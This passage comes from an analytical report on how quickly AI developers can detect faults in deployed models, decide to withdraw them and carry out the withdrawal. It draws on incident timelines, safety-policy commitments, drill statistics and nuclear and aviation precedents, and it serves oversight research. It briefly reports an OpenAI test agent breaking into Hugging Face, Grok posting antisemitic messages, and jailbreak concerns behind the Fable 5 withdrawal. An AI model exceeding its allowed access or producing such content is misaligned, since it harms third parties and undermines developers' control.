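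Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks and reported that several less capable ones could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, the withdrawal prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. The episode is some evidence of how quickly a company can switch off a model, but almost no evidence of how much harm that prevents.

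### Grok, and three bugs in Claude

In July 2025 the Grok account on the social network X, run by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed a change to the code that fed the bot its instructions, not the underlying model. The change went live at about 23:00 Pacific time on 7 July. Staff noticed the posts the next morning and disabled the bot shortly after 15:00, so the fault lasted about 16 hours. xAI did not say what time staff recognised the problem, so it is unclear how much of the day they spent deciding to disable the bot and how much they spent doing it. Disabling it was easy because it was one account on a platform under the same ownership, and staff could leave the separate Grok app running.

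Subtler faults can last much longer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes bugs in the systems that serve Claude. The first began on 5 August, when a routing error sent 0.8 per cent of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a different purpose. On 29 August a routine change to how traffic was shared out greatly increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August.

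Users had been reporting problems since early August, but Anthropic could not easily distinguish these reports from the usual complaints, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Its own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Two other bugs with overlapping symptoms appeared on 25 August, making the problem harder to diagnose.

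Anthropic began deploying the routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. It finished on its own platform on 16 September and on Amazon's cloud service on 18 September, so the fault lasted 42 to 44 days, depending on the channel. Anthropic rolled back the change that produced the stray characters on 2 September, after eight days. These bugs were not catastrophic, and a company may work faster when lives are at stake. But they are the best-documented example of a fault in a deployed model that was hard to see clearly, and detection took more than half of the time.

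At the other extreme, an engineer's mistake at OpenAI on 24 June 2025 sent much of its API traffic to the wrong service, and most of the requests failed. According to OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025), staff removed the faulty routing rule and restored service 13 minutes after the problem began. An outage triggers alarms automatically, and nobody has to debate whether it is serious.

| Case | Detection | Decision | Execution | Whole response |
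|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 2 to 3 days | A day or less | About 24 hours | About 5 days |
| Fable 5 | Unknown; at most 3 days | 17 to 41 hours | 4 h 38 min | 3 to 4 days from release |
| Grok | Overnight, hour unknown | Within the same day | Not separated from decision | About 16 hours |
| Claude routing bug | More than 3 weeks | Unknown | 12 to 14 days | 42 to 44 days |
| OpenAI routing rule | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated | 13 minutes |

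For Fable 5, the decision column shows the time from Amazon's warning to the government's order, because Anthropic never decided that the model was dangerous.

### Decision delay and commercial pressure

None of these companies had to withdraw a model that customers had depended on for months. Managers might well hesitate in that situation, and these cases don't test whether they would.

OpenAI's routine retirements give some idea of the resistance to withdrawing a model. The company plans to remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, with notice and a newer model ready to replace it. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes one customer who intends to cancel a subscription over the decision and another who considers a version of GPT-5.6 the only model usable for cybersecurity research. Businesses also plan around published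 dates. In its technical documentation page *Claude Fable 5*, AWS promises that the model will not reach the end of its life before June 2027 and will have legacy status for at least six months. An emergency withdrawal would mean breaking that kind of promise within hours.

In autumn 2026, developers decided several times to hold models back before release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. In late November, shortly after its stock market debut, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. These decisions show that developers will sometimes accept a commercial cost for safety. They don't show how fast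 developers would act after release, when a withdrawal also takes away something customers already use.

A rollback trigger has to name a measure and a level, or the decision stage can last as long as people disagree about whether the model has got worse. On 29 October OpenAI released a new version of GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, which gave shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reported that it made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of the measures OpenAI used. Its score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. OpenAI published these results with the update and released it anyway, presumably because it thought the improvements in tone justified the release and the error rates were still lower than those of the August model. That may have been reasonable, but if a developer commits in its safety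 case to rolling back a model "if it gets worse", a reviewer cannot tell whether an update like this would qualify.

No one has shown that commercial pressure delayed a withdrawal in any of these cases. The closest is the GPT-4o launch, when users' approval outweighed the testers' doubts. Anthropic's reported refusal to withdraw Fable 5 is ambiguous because the company had an obvious commercial interest in keeping the model online, but also a technical argument that its later tests supported. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered, and the people involved may not be able to either.

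### When the promised clocks start

Companies' published safety policies contain many commitments to stop, but few include a time limit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve developers. Nine of the policies set conditions for halting deployment plans and eight for halting development. METR defines the deployment conditions as commitments to stop deploying a model if dangerous capabilities emerge before suitable safeguards are ready. A test result triggers that kind of commitment, and a reviewer can't tell from it how soon a live model would go offline if its safeguards failed.

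Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy said the company would replace a deployed model with a less capable one if the model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could supply and interim measures did not reduce the risk enough. Anthropic promised to act "promptly", and it has since rewritten the policy. xAI's 2025 Risk Management Framework said the company would temporarily shut a system down if it determined that leaving it running would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe.

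Anthropic made a more specific pledge in June 2026, after the Fable 5 episode. For the most severe class of jailbreaks, it will immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations "upon confirmation of severity". It will judge severity by how much capability the jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it.

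| Commitment | The clock starts when | The clock stops when | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's jailbreak pledge | Anthropic confirms the severity | It begins deploying preliminary mitigations | "Immediately" |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, version 2.2 | Anthropic finds that the model needs safeguards it cannot yet supply | Interim measures or a weaker model are in place | "Promptly" |
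| xAI's framework | xAI determines that running the system makes a catastrophe materially likelier | The system is offline | None stated |
| OpenAI's Control Room | Staff decide to intervene | The research workload stops | 35 seconds |
| The example from Clymer and colleagues | The developer identifies the danger | The developer has corrected the deployment | One month |

All of these clocks start after detection, and some also start after a decision. For the GPT-4o update, none could have started until the weekend was nearly over, when more than half of the eventual response time had passed. For the Claude routing bug, they would have left more than three weeks unmeasured.

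Anthropic's clock might also never start. If the pledge had been in force on 11 June, the Amazon report would probably not have started it, since Anthropic considered the finding minor. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, where much of the harm would come before the response. The pledge does not mention withdrawal, and the clock stops when staff begin to deploy a mitigation, which could be a new filter that takes days to reach every user.

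Anthropic was describing a draft framework, and a rule that pulled a model after every unverified report would be unworkable because anyone could take a competitor offline by sending one. The company is also setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, which should shorten detection for problems that people report. A developer who wanted credit for speed could keep the confirmation step but limit how long it can take, for example by treating a report as severe if nobody has assessed it within 12 hours. OpenAI's training guidelines already include a similar rule for alerts that nobody acknowledges.

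Existing legal deadlines concern reporting, and a company could meet those in California's Senate Bill 53 with the model still running. The law gives large developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to tell the state, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### How much weight the cases can bear

Five cases are too few to estimate how long the slowest responses take, and the companies supplied almost all of the dates. The exception is Willison's log, which covers only the last stage of one withdrawal on one account. Companies choose what to publish, and they tend to leave out when someone first became worried. That is the most embarrassing time to disclose, and a safety case needs it more than any other.

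The sample is also likely to be biased towards fast responses. If a harmful model stays online because nobody notices the problem, or because managers spend months arguing about it, there is no withdrawal to study. The Claude bugs are in the record only because Anthropic chose to describe them.

A model's age also affects how quickly it can be withdrawn. Fable 5 had been available for three days when Anthropic switched it off, and the GPT-4o update for about as long when OpenAI started the rollback. Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but very few of them could have built anything lasting on it by then. On GitHub's business plans it was off until an administrator enabled it. In both cases an older model that customers already knew was available to replace it. Withdrawing a model after a year would probably take longer, because hospitals and banks would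 have tested their software against it and the previous version might no longer be running anywhere.

The Fable 5 timing is especially hard to generalise because the government ordered the withdrawal. Anthropic thought the order was mistaken but complied within an evening because it was legally required to. According to Sacks, the company had already declined to withdraw the model voluntarily, so without the order it might have taken weeks to decide, or kept the model online. A developer can cite the 4 hours 38 minutes as evidence of how quickly a withdrawal can be carried out, though the figure probably overstates the time needed, since some of it may have gone on lawyers and announcements. It is not evidence of how quickly the company would decide to withdraw a model on its own.

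The credit a developer could claim depends heavily on which case it uses. In the earlier worked example of steady harm over 30 days, a developer that used 4 hours 38 minutes as its response time would claim that withdrawal averts just under 72 per cent of the harm. With the five days of the GPT-4o update, the figure would be 60 per cent. With the six weeks of the Claude routing bug, it would be zero, because the harm would have ended before the fix was complete.

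## Rehearsals, and how other industries test an emergency response before counting it

A developer that has never withdrawn a model in an emergency, or has done so only once, can still produce evidence by rehearsing. Chemical plants, nuclear power stations and aircraft manufacturers also have to show that people will respond to a rare emergency in time. These industries have argued for decades about what counts as proof, and some of their arguments apply almost unchanged to rollback.

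### When an operator and an alarm count as a safeguard

Engineers at chemical plants and refineries use layer-of-protection analysis to decide whether a plant has enough safeguards. They start with an event that could lead to an accident, such as a valve sticking open, and estimate how often it will happen. They then multiply that frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails. If the valve sticks once in ten years and two safeguards each fail one time in ten, the accident should happen about once in a thousand years.

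Engineers may include a safeguard in the multiplication only if it meets three requirements. It must be effective, meaning it can stop the accident by itself and in time. It must be independent of the event that started the accident and of every other safeguard in the calculation. It must also be auditable, so that an outsider can test it and inspect the records. Training and written procedures don't count as safeguards by themselves, although they affect how well the safeguards work.

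An operator's response to an alarm can pass these tests. Engineers usually assume that the operator fails one time in ten if the alarm is clear and the action is simple and written down. The operator must also have enough time to respond, commonly at least ten minutes, though some companies require more. An operator with less than the minimum gets no credit, however good the training. The one-in-ten figure is a convention for rough calculations and isn't derived from a particular control room's record.

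A developer can't assume that rollback will work as reliably as a plant operator's response to an alarm. The operator closes one valve in a building he works in every day and doesn't need anyone's permission. Staff who roll back a widely used model may have to interpret an ambiguous report, persuade a senior manager and ask other companies to act. The earlier worked example set q at 0.9, which is the same one-in-ten failure rate, and a developer would need evidence to justify it.

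### Time available and time required

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a fuller method for judging human responses, which it developed for fires. Its rules for older reactors require that one set of the equipment needed to keep the reactor safely shut down survive any fire. Plants usually comply by separating duplicate equipment, for example with a wall that can withstand a fire for three hours. Some plants instead ask for an exemption and propose that staff go to the equipment and operate it by hand. A developer who offers rollback in place of a stronger safeguard makes a similar proposal.

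NRC reviewers judge these proposals using the NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007). The method compares the time available with the time required. The time available runs from the signal that staff need to act until harm would occur if they did nothing. The time required covers everything staff do after the signal: working out what is wrong, deciding to act, fetching equipment, walking to the place, doing the job and checking that it worked.

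An action is feasible if staff can finish it within the time available. To be reliable, it must also be repeatable by different crews under varying conditions with a high success rate. The NRC gives the example of an action that succeeds once in three attempts, which is feasible but not necessarily reliable. Most of the published AI withdrawals are evidence of feasibility. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in 4 hours 38 minutes, which shows that the company can remove a model from its own API in an evening but gives little evidence of how often it would succeed.

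To establish reliability, the NRC wants extra time added to what a demonstration took, because a real fire is harder. Doors may be locked, a valve handle may be stiff, charged fire hoses may block the corridor, and smoke and noise slow people down. In a demonstration, operators often have to simulate turning a valve because they cannot turn the real one while the reactor is running. People also differ in strength, memory and how they react to pressure. In 2004 the NRC convened an expert panel to estimate how much time to add for these factors.

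The NRC expects more evidence when staff have less time and the job is more complicated. If they have several hours for a simple job, it expects a short analysis and may accept a rehearsal of a similar but harder action. If they have tens of minutes at most for a complicated job, it expects much more and warns that its method may be unable to settle the question. The same rule is sensible for AI. A developer whose hazard takes three months to build up and whose staff can withdraw the model in a day needs less elaborate evidence than one responding to a jailbreak that works within hours.

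The NRC also requires that the people who carry out the manual actions be additional to the fire brigade, since firefighters will be busy. The engineers who would roll back a model are probably the same ones who would investigate what went wrong with it, so a developer should check that it has enough engineers to do both at once. The NRC also distinguishes preventive actions, which staff take as soon as they know there is a fire, from reactive ones, which wait for a diagnosis of what the fire has damaged. A rule that staff roll back on a specified alarm, before they understand its cause, would make rollback preventive and remove most of the decision time.

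The NRC measures time from when staff get the signal, which works for fires because they tend to be obvious. For rollback, the time available has to be measured from when the hazard begins, and the time required has to include detection.

### The argument over portable pumps

After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, US nuclear plants started a programme called FLEX, buying portable pumps and generators that staff could move into place if the installed ones failed. Plant owners then wanted credit for this equipment in their risk assessments, which the NRC consults when an owner asks to change how a plant operates. The dispute that followed is the closest precedent for deciding whether to credit rollback, because the equipment existed but nobody knew how often it would work.

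As a shortcut, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, proposed in a white paper that analysts start by assuming that plant staff fail to deploy the equipment one time in ten, and adjust from there. NRC staff answered in *NRR\DRA PRA Licensing Branch Comments on Industry White Papers for Crediting FLEX* (2015) that the figure was "not supported by any analyses or data". They added that deployment might take several actions, and that the white paper did not allow for one mistake making the next more likely.

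The NRC staff's more serious objection was that plants had timed the deployment in exercises under ordinary conditions. NEI argued that extreme weather was unlikely to coincide with a need for the equipment, so its average figure already covered such cases. Staff replied that this might be true of a breakdown inside the plant, but a storm or earthquake creates the need for the pumps and the bad conditions at the same time. The white paper doubled the failure probability for adverse conditions. Staff thought that might be too little, since the conditions could make deployment impossible.

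The same problem affects rollback. Developers routinely replace one model with another, but usually on a date they chose and with engineers standing by. An emergency rollback might coincide with a cyberattack on the company, a surge of traffic or a dispute with the government, any of which could both create the need for the rollback and slow it down.

NRC staff conceded that a cautious single figure might be good enough for narrow purposes, such as judging how serious an inspection finding is. In comments on draft industry guidance, they asked the drafters to avoid wording that might lead a plant owner to conclude that following NEI 12-06, the manual for setting up the FLEX programme, was enough to earn credit. They also wanted the guidance to exclude equipment stored off site. The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2016) lists a March 2016 workshop on the staff's comments, and NEI later issued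 its guidance on credit for FLEX equipment as NEI 16-06.

Evidence accumulated slowly. Presley (2017), in *Modeling of Portable Mitigation Equipment in PRA*, a presentation for the industry's research institute, called the data on how often portable equipment fails "extremely limited". NRC staff noted that many methods for estimating human error assumed staff could not do jobs such as connecting a portable pump, so analysts who used those methods could give no credit for them. Montecalvo (2020), in *NRC's audit results for the PWROG's FLEX OpE data collection and analysis*, reported that the NRC had given some credit by September 2020, but he still listed data as one of two remaining challenges.

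Much of the operating record came from maintenance, and NRC auditors questioned whether it represented authentic starts of the equipment, which a reliability estimate needs. A pump that starts for a technician who has just serviced it may not start in an emergency. By the same reasoning, a developer's hundred smooth model launches are weak evidence that an emergency rollback would work.

*Applying HRA to FLEX* (Cooper and Franklin, 2020), an NRC report, describes an attempt to better estimate the likelihood of human error. Analysts from the NRC and the industry visited two plants, developed three detailed accident scenarios with people who knew the equipment, and then separately estimated how likely staff were to make each mistake. Their estimates generally agreed to within a factor of ten, with a few outliers, and the participants judged the results credible. But a factor of ten is a large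 disagreement for a safety case with a tight numerical limit. If one expert thinks a rollback will fail one time in 20 and another thinks one time in two, the developer has no usable value for q.

Cooper and Franklin also warned that times from the plants' own exercises may not fit a risk assessment, partly because the exercises measured success differently. A developer can make the same mistake by ending its drill when an engineer's screen shows that the rollback is complete, while a reseller's customers are still getting answers from the old model. Cooper and Franklin would give no credit for using the equipment outside the original emergency plan unless there was adequate time and staff had "strong and unambiguous" instructions on when to deploy it.

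### Ninety seconds to leave an aircraft

Under the US rule 14 CFR 25.803, the manufacturer of an airliner with more than 44 passenger seats must show that everyone on a full aircraft, including the crew, can reach the ground within 90 seconds. The regulator normally requires a real demonstration, though it can accept a combination of analysis and testing that provides equivalent data.

The rules are designed to make the demonstration difficult. It takes place in darkness, and passengers can use no more than half of the exits. Organisers scatter bags, blankets and pillows in the aisles. At least 35 per cent of the passengers must be over 50 and at least 40 per cent must be female. The crew must come from ordinary airline service.

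Critics nonetheless complain that the test is unrealistic. All the passengers are in normal health, so nobody has a broken leg or uses a wheelchair, and dolls stand in for infants. The cabin has no smoke or fire. Unlike real passengers, the volunteers expect to evacuate and know they are safe. People in real evacuations also stop to collect their luggage or look for their children.

Passing the 90-second test shows, in the NRC's terms, that evacuation is feasible, but the result isn't a forecast of how long a real evacuation would take. The manufacturer can fairly reply that nobody should set fire to a cabin full of volunteers, and that a standard test lets a regulator compare designs. AI developers will face the same trade-off, because the most realistic drill would remove a model that customers are relying on.

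### When two safeguards share a monitor

The requirement that safeguards be independent is particularly hard for AI developers to meet. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, advise developers to use several independent measures in each of the most important areas of safety. They illustrate why independence matters with an accident in January 1961, when a US bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One of the bombs began its detonation process. The fall disengaged one of its four safety mechanisms, the break-up of the aircraft disabled two others, and only the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented the explosion.

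The failure probabilities of the four mechanisms can be multiplied only if the mechanisms fail independently. If each fails one time in ten, multiplying gives an estimate that all four will fail together once in 10,000 accidents. That estimate is invalid if one accident can defeat three of them.

Suppose an AI developer can respond to people who misuse its model by banning their accounts or by rolling the model back. Both responses depend on the same monitoring software, which misses 20 per cent of serious misuse. When the software detects misuse, each response fails 10 per cent of the time, independently of the other.

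Each response alone succeeds 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, of the time, and so fails 28 per cent of the time. If the developer treats the two as independent, it will multiply 28 per cent by itself and claim that both fail in about 8 per cent of cases. But neither a ban nor a rollback happens when the monitor misses something. Both responses therefore fail in the 20 per cent of cases that the monitor misses, plus 1 per cent of the rest, for a total of 20.8 per cent.

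| How the developer counts | Share of misuse that neither response stops |
|---|---|
| Bans alone, or rollback alone | 28% |
| Both, wrongly treated as independent | 7.8% |
| Both, with the shared monitor | 20.8% |
| Both, with a separate source of reports that catches half of what the monitor misses | 10.9% |

The wrong calculation understates the remaining misuse by a factor of more than two and a half. An engineer who strictly followed the rules of layer-of-protection analysis would credit only one of the two responses and use the 28 per cent. That slightly overstates the risk, which is better than understating it. Judging by the last row of the table, money would be better spent on a second way of noticing problems, such as a reward scheme for outsiders who report them, which nearly halves the misuse that gets through.

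Shared monitors are easy to find because they appear on a diagram, but a developer should also look for shared people. If one on-call engineer approves both bans and rollbacks, both could be delayed because she is asleep. The hazard can also disable the response directly. An attacker who breaks into a developer's model release system could tamper with both a model and the switch for withdrawing it, so rollback would get little credit against that attack.

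### What a rollback drill should include

Most organisations begin with a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an invented emergency. It is cheap and often useful, because staff may discover that nobody knows who can order a rollback at the weekend, or that the only person with the reseller's phone number has left. But people talking about a task can't measure how long it takes, and they tend to assume that each step works. A tabletop exercise can therefore improve a plan, but it gives a reviewer no reason to raise q or shorten T.

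A drill that could support a claim about response time would have these features.

| Feature of the drill | What an easier drill would miss |
|---|---|
| Staff get no warning | Time spent reaching people and finding instructions |
| It takes place at night or on a weekend | Fewer staff, and managers who don't answer |
| Engineers use the same tools and permissions as in a real rollback | Expired passwords, or too few machines to run the older model |
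| The person with real authority makes the decision | Hesitation over the cost, and disputes about who decides |
| Cloud resellers take part | Delay at companies the developer does not control |
| The replacement model answers real requests | Customer software that no longer works with it |
| An observer times detection, decision and execution separately | Which stage is slow |

Before the drill, the developer should write down what counts as success. For a safety case, that means no covered surface serves the model after a deadline, which should be based on an estimate of how fast the harm would build up. Without a deadline set in advance, staff who take nine hours may decide afterwards that this was fast enough. Observers also need their own evidence of when each surface stopped serving the model. A script on each surface that sends a request every minute, as Willison's did during the Fable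 5 suspension, would provide it with little effort.

Combining all of these features in one drill is hard. Managers who know they are in a drill will order the rollback without hesitating, because the order has no consequences for them. To measure hesitation, the observers have to convince managers that the emergency is real. But if the observers then let the order go through, they cut off every customer for an invented reason.

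The developer can rehearse rollback with two kinds of drill. In a decision drill, someone outside the response team puts a realistic false report into the normal alert channel at, say, 02:40 on a Sunday. The team handles it as real, and an observer intercepts the rollback order just before anyone carries it out. In an execution drill, engineers switch the model off for a few per cent of customers or in one region. The decision drill doesn't test the switch itself, and the execution drill may miss problems that appear only at full scale, such as a shortage of machines for the older model. A developer could check for some of these problems when it retires an old model, by removing it through the emergency route instead of gradually.

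After a few decision drills, staff may suspect that any alarming report is another drill and respond less urgently to a real emergency. The developer can limit this by running drills infrequently and never punishing anyone for treating a drill as real, but infrequent drills produce little data.

Resellers probably need to be required by contract to take part in drills, because they have little reason to join one at 03:00 otherwise. A drill before the Fable 5 suspension might have shown whether the four hours before AWS's notice were spent on reaching the reseller, on the reseller's own procedures, or only on its announcement.

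Neither kind of drill measures how long a real problem would go unnoticed, because in both someone tells the team about the problem. Testing detection requires separate exercises in which staff plant a fault and wait to see who finds it.

### How many drills a claim needs

If a rollback has an unknown probability p of failing, the chance that n independent drills all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten successes in a row would happen about 0.1 per cent of the time if p were 50 per cent, and about 60 per cent of the time if p were 5 per cent. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of p that would produce n successes in a row less than 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a largest plausible p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

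After 30 drills without a failure, a developer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one rollback in ten will fail. Lowering that limit to one in a hundred takes 300 drills without a failure. If regulators had no other information, the single evacuation demonstration would rule out only failure rates above 95 per cent, at the same confidence level.

Response times need a slightly different calculation. A reviewer worried about slow responses might ask for the 95th percentile, the time that only one response in 20 exceeds. Each drill has a 95 per cent chance of finishing within that time, so the chance that all n drills do is 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent once n reaches 59. The slowest of 59 drills is therefore an upper limit for the 95th percentile, with 95 per cent confidence. This method works for any distribution of response times, which is useful when the distribution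 has a long tail.

| Drills, all successful | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) | Chance that the slowest drill is at or beyond the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 23% |
| 10 | 26% | 40% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 79% |
| 59 | 5% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | Over 99.9% |

After five drills, a developer can be 97 per cent confident that the median response time is no longer than the slowest drill. But half of all responses are slower than the median, and in the earlier example of accelerating harm, the one response in ten that was slow caused 99 per cent of the damage.

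The developer in the first example needed rollback to avert more than three quarters of catastrophes. If rollback were instant and reached every copy, the developer would need 11 clean drills to support that claim. With coverage at 80 per cent, the failure rate would have to be below 6.25 per cent, which takes 47 clean drills to show. With the four-day response as well, no number of drills would be enough, because the delay and the missing coverage would keep rollback from averting that many catastrophes even if it never failed.

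A developer could object that the 95 per cent limit is too pessimistic, since it uses the worst plausible failure rate instead of the most likely one. An alternative is to start by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely and update on the results. After n clean drills, the average estimate of the failure rate is then 1/(n + 2), which is about 8 per cent after ten drills, compared with a limit of 26 per cent. This number fits the formula for harm averted better, because the formula uses an average. The choice depends on what starting point a reviewer accepts, and with only ten drills the starting point strongly affects the estimate. Reviewers who presume that a system is unsafe until proven safe are unlikely to start by treating a 1 per cent failure rate as just as likely as a 99 per cent one. The 95 per cent limit has the advantage that a developer can't lower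 it by making optimistic assumptions.

If one of 30 drills fails, the highest plausible failure rate rises from 9.5 to about 15 per cent, and the developer needs 46 drills in total, with no further failures, to bring it back below 10 per cent. A team under pressure will be tempted to call the failed drill a practice run. To prevent this, the developer should register every drill before it starts and report all of them, including any that staff abandoned halfway.

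The calculations also assume that the drills are independent. Ten drills in one afternoon with the same crew provide closer to one drill's worth of evidence than ten. Drills that always use the same scenario will keep missing the same weakness.

Few companies will run 59 realistic drills a year, but they can get more from the effort by testing the stages at different rates. Engineers can automate the switch and test it every day on a small share of traffic, and a year of clean tests would put the switch's failure rate below 1 per cent. Decision drills might happen monthly, and 12 clean ones would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 22 per cent. Practising the switch more often would then barely improve the case, because most of the remaining doubt is about the human decision.

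### Why old drills lose value

These calculations treat the drills as repeated trials of one system, but a developer's system changes constantly. The developer releases a new model that needs different machines, signs up another reseller, or deletes the older model that staff had practised restoring. The manager who used to order rollbacks may leave and be replaced by someone who has never ordered one.

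Suppose a company completes 30 clean drills, moves its models to a new set of data centres, and then completes five more. Its highest plausible failure rate is about 8 per cent if it counts all 35 drills, and 45 per cent if it counts only the five since the move. Which drills should count depends on the stage they tested. Drills of the decision stage should still count after the move, because the same people are deciding, but drills of the switch probably should not. If the manager changes instead, the switch drills should still count and the decision drills probably should not.

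If a drill fails because of an expired password and engineers fix the process that let it expire, they have a reason to remove the failure from the record, since the system that failed no longer exists. But the earlier successes came from the old system too, so if they drop the failure, they should also restart the count of successes at zero for the stage they changed.

People also get out of practice. The NRC asks plants to repeat their demonstrations periodically to show that staff are still proficient, even if the plant has not changed. AI developers change their systems much faster than nuclear plants do. A safety case could list in advance the changes that would invalidate the results of each kind of drill. It could also set an expiry date for those results, so that a company that stops rehearsing loses the credit even if no reviewer notices.

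### What AI developers and standards bodies ask for

Developers already test some safeguards in a similar way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members develop the most capable models, recommends testing safeguards one at a time and together. Testing them individually makes it easier to find the weak component, and testing them together can expose faults that appear only in combination. The same argument supports drilling the decision to roll back and its execution separately, then occasionally drilling the whole sequence.

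The Forum's examples of testing are internal safety teams, outside testers, access for researchers, rewards for people who report flaws, and exercises in which one team attacks while another defends. These mostly test whether an attacker can get past a safeguard. The Forum lists the common responses to a detected problem as blocking or changing an answer, ending a session, sending the case to a human reviewer and, in severe cases, contacting the police. Withdrawing the model is a much larger step. The Forum's report also excludes risk governance, which covers who may order a withdrawal. An attack-and-defence exercise could become a rollback drill fairly easily if the defenders had to withdraw the model and someone timed them.

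Ee and colleagues compared the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made at the White House in July 2023 with cybersecurity frameworks. They found room for further commitments or legislation on monitoring models after release and responding to incidents. NIST, the US standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework calls for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities for deactivating a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use, but an organisation could have these in place without ever having tried the mechanism. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its type. As with California's law, a developer could file on time with the model still running.

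*AI Security Priorities* and Clymer and colleagues' footnote both call for rehearsals, but neither gives a number that a reviewer could put into a safety case. The most prominent number from a developer is OpenAI's 35 seconds for its Control Room. To use it, a reviewer would need to know how many times staff had tried the system, how long the slowest attempt took, and whether the people involved knew that a test was coming. OpenAI would also have to repeat the exercise on ChatGPT.

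## Which copies and channels a rollback reaches

Rehearsing a rollback on its own app doesn't show a developer whether it can roll back a copy of the model running in a customer's data centre. A model is, in practice, a large file of weights, the numbers that training adjusts to determine how the model responds. Anyone with the file and powerful enough computers can run the model. A developer's ability to end access therefore depends mostly on who holds the file and whether the developer can make them stop using it.

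### The surfaces, from most to least control

| Surface | Who can end access | How | What would show that it had ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own apps | The developer | Point the apps at another model | Test requests from ordinary accounts get the replacement |
| The developer's staff and internal agents | The developer | Stop the jobs and cancel the agents' passwords and keys | No running job has the weights loaded |
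| The API | The developer | Refuse or redirect requests for the model | Test requests from outside fail or get the replacement |
| Pinned and fine-tuned versions | The developer | Disable each version by name | Requests for each version fail |
| Cloud resellers | The reseller, when the developer asks | Remove the model from the reseller's service | Test requests through the reseller, and its logs |
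| Isolated installations | The customer | Delete the files or let a licence expire | An inspection, or the customer's signed statement |
| Devices | The developer if the device is online, otherwise its owner | Send a software update | Each device reports the new version |
| Downloadable weights | Everyone who has a copy | Delete it | Nothing practical |
| Stolen weights | The thief, or police who find the copy | Delete or seize it | Nothing practical |

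A rollback can easily miss pinned versions, the dated versions of a model that many API customers request so that their software doesn't change whenever the developer updates it. If staff roll back by pointing the model's general name at an older version, requests that specify the faulty version by date still reach it.

Fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained further on their own examples, usually inherit the original's faults and have their own names. O'Brien and colleagues list retracting particular fine-tuned copies as a possible correction. But staff can't transfer a customer's fine-tuning to an older model. They would have to train the older model on the same examples, and the customer would have to test the result. Until then, the developer can either cut off the customers who have built most on the model or leave them on the faulty version.

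The developer fully controls internal use of its model but may leave it out of a rollback plan written for customers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began inside an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so withdrawing every public product would have made no difference. If a developer withdraws a model internally, engineers who use it to write and check code lose it during the emergency.

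As the Fable 5 suspension showed, products that pass requests on to the developer lose access when the developer's API stops serving the model, but a cloud company that runs the model on its own machines has to remove it itself. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it gave a date for its own four products and said only that AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry would follow as quickly as possible. A safety case should treat each cloud company as a separate channel with its own response time.

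An isolated installation runs on a network with no connection to the internet, for example in a defence ministry or a bank. The developer can't send it a command and may not know how much people use it. One solution is a licence that expires unless the customer enters a new key. If the licence lasts 30 days and the developer stops issuing keys as soon as it recognises a problem, the copy will run for another 15 days on average and 30 at worst. A shorter licence would stop it sooner, but would make it more likely that a hospital's system fails because someone forgot to renew. A customer with enough skill might remove the check.

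Phones, cars and laptops can run smaller models without contacting the developer. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point notes that someone would have to find every copy of a model before shutting it down. A developer can send an update, but a phone that is switched off won't receive it, and some owners turn updates off. The developer should count a device as rolled back only if it has reported the change.

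Nobody can withdraw weights that other people have downloaded. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online for anyone to copy. Stolen weights can't be withdrawn either, and the developer may not know they were taken. Cloud companies can sometimes help, because a large model needs expensive machines that many people rent. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers plan with these companies, which could cut off a customer they found running a stolen model.

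### Proving that access has ended

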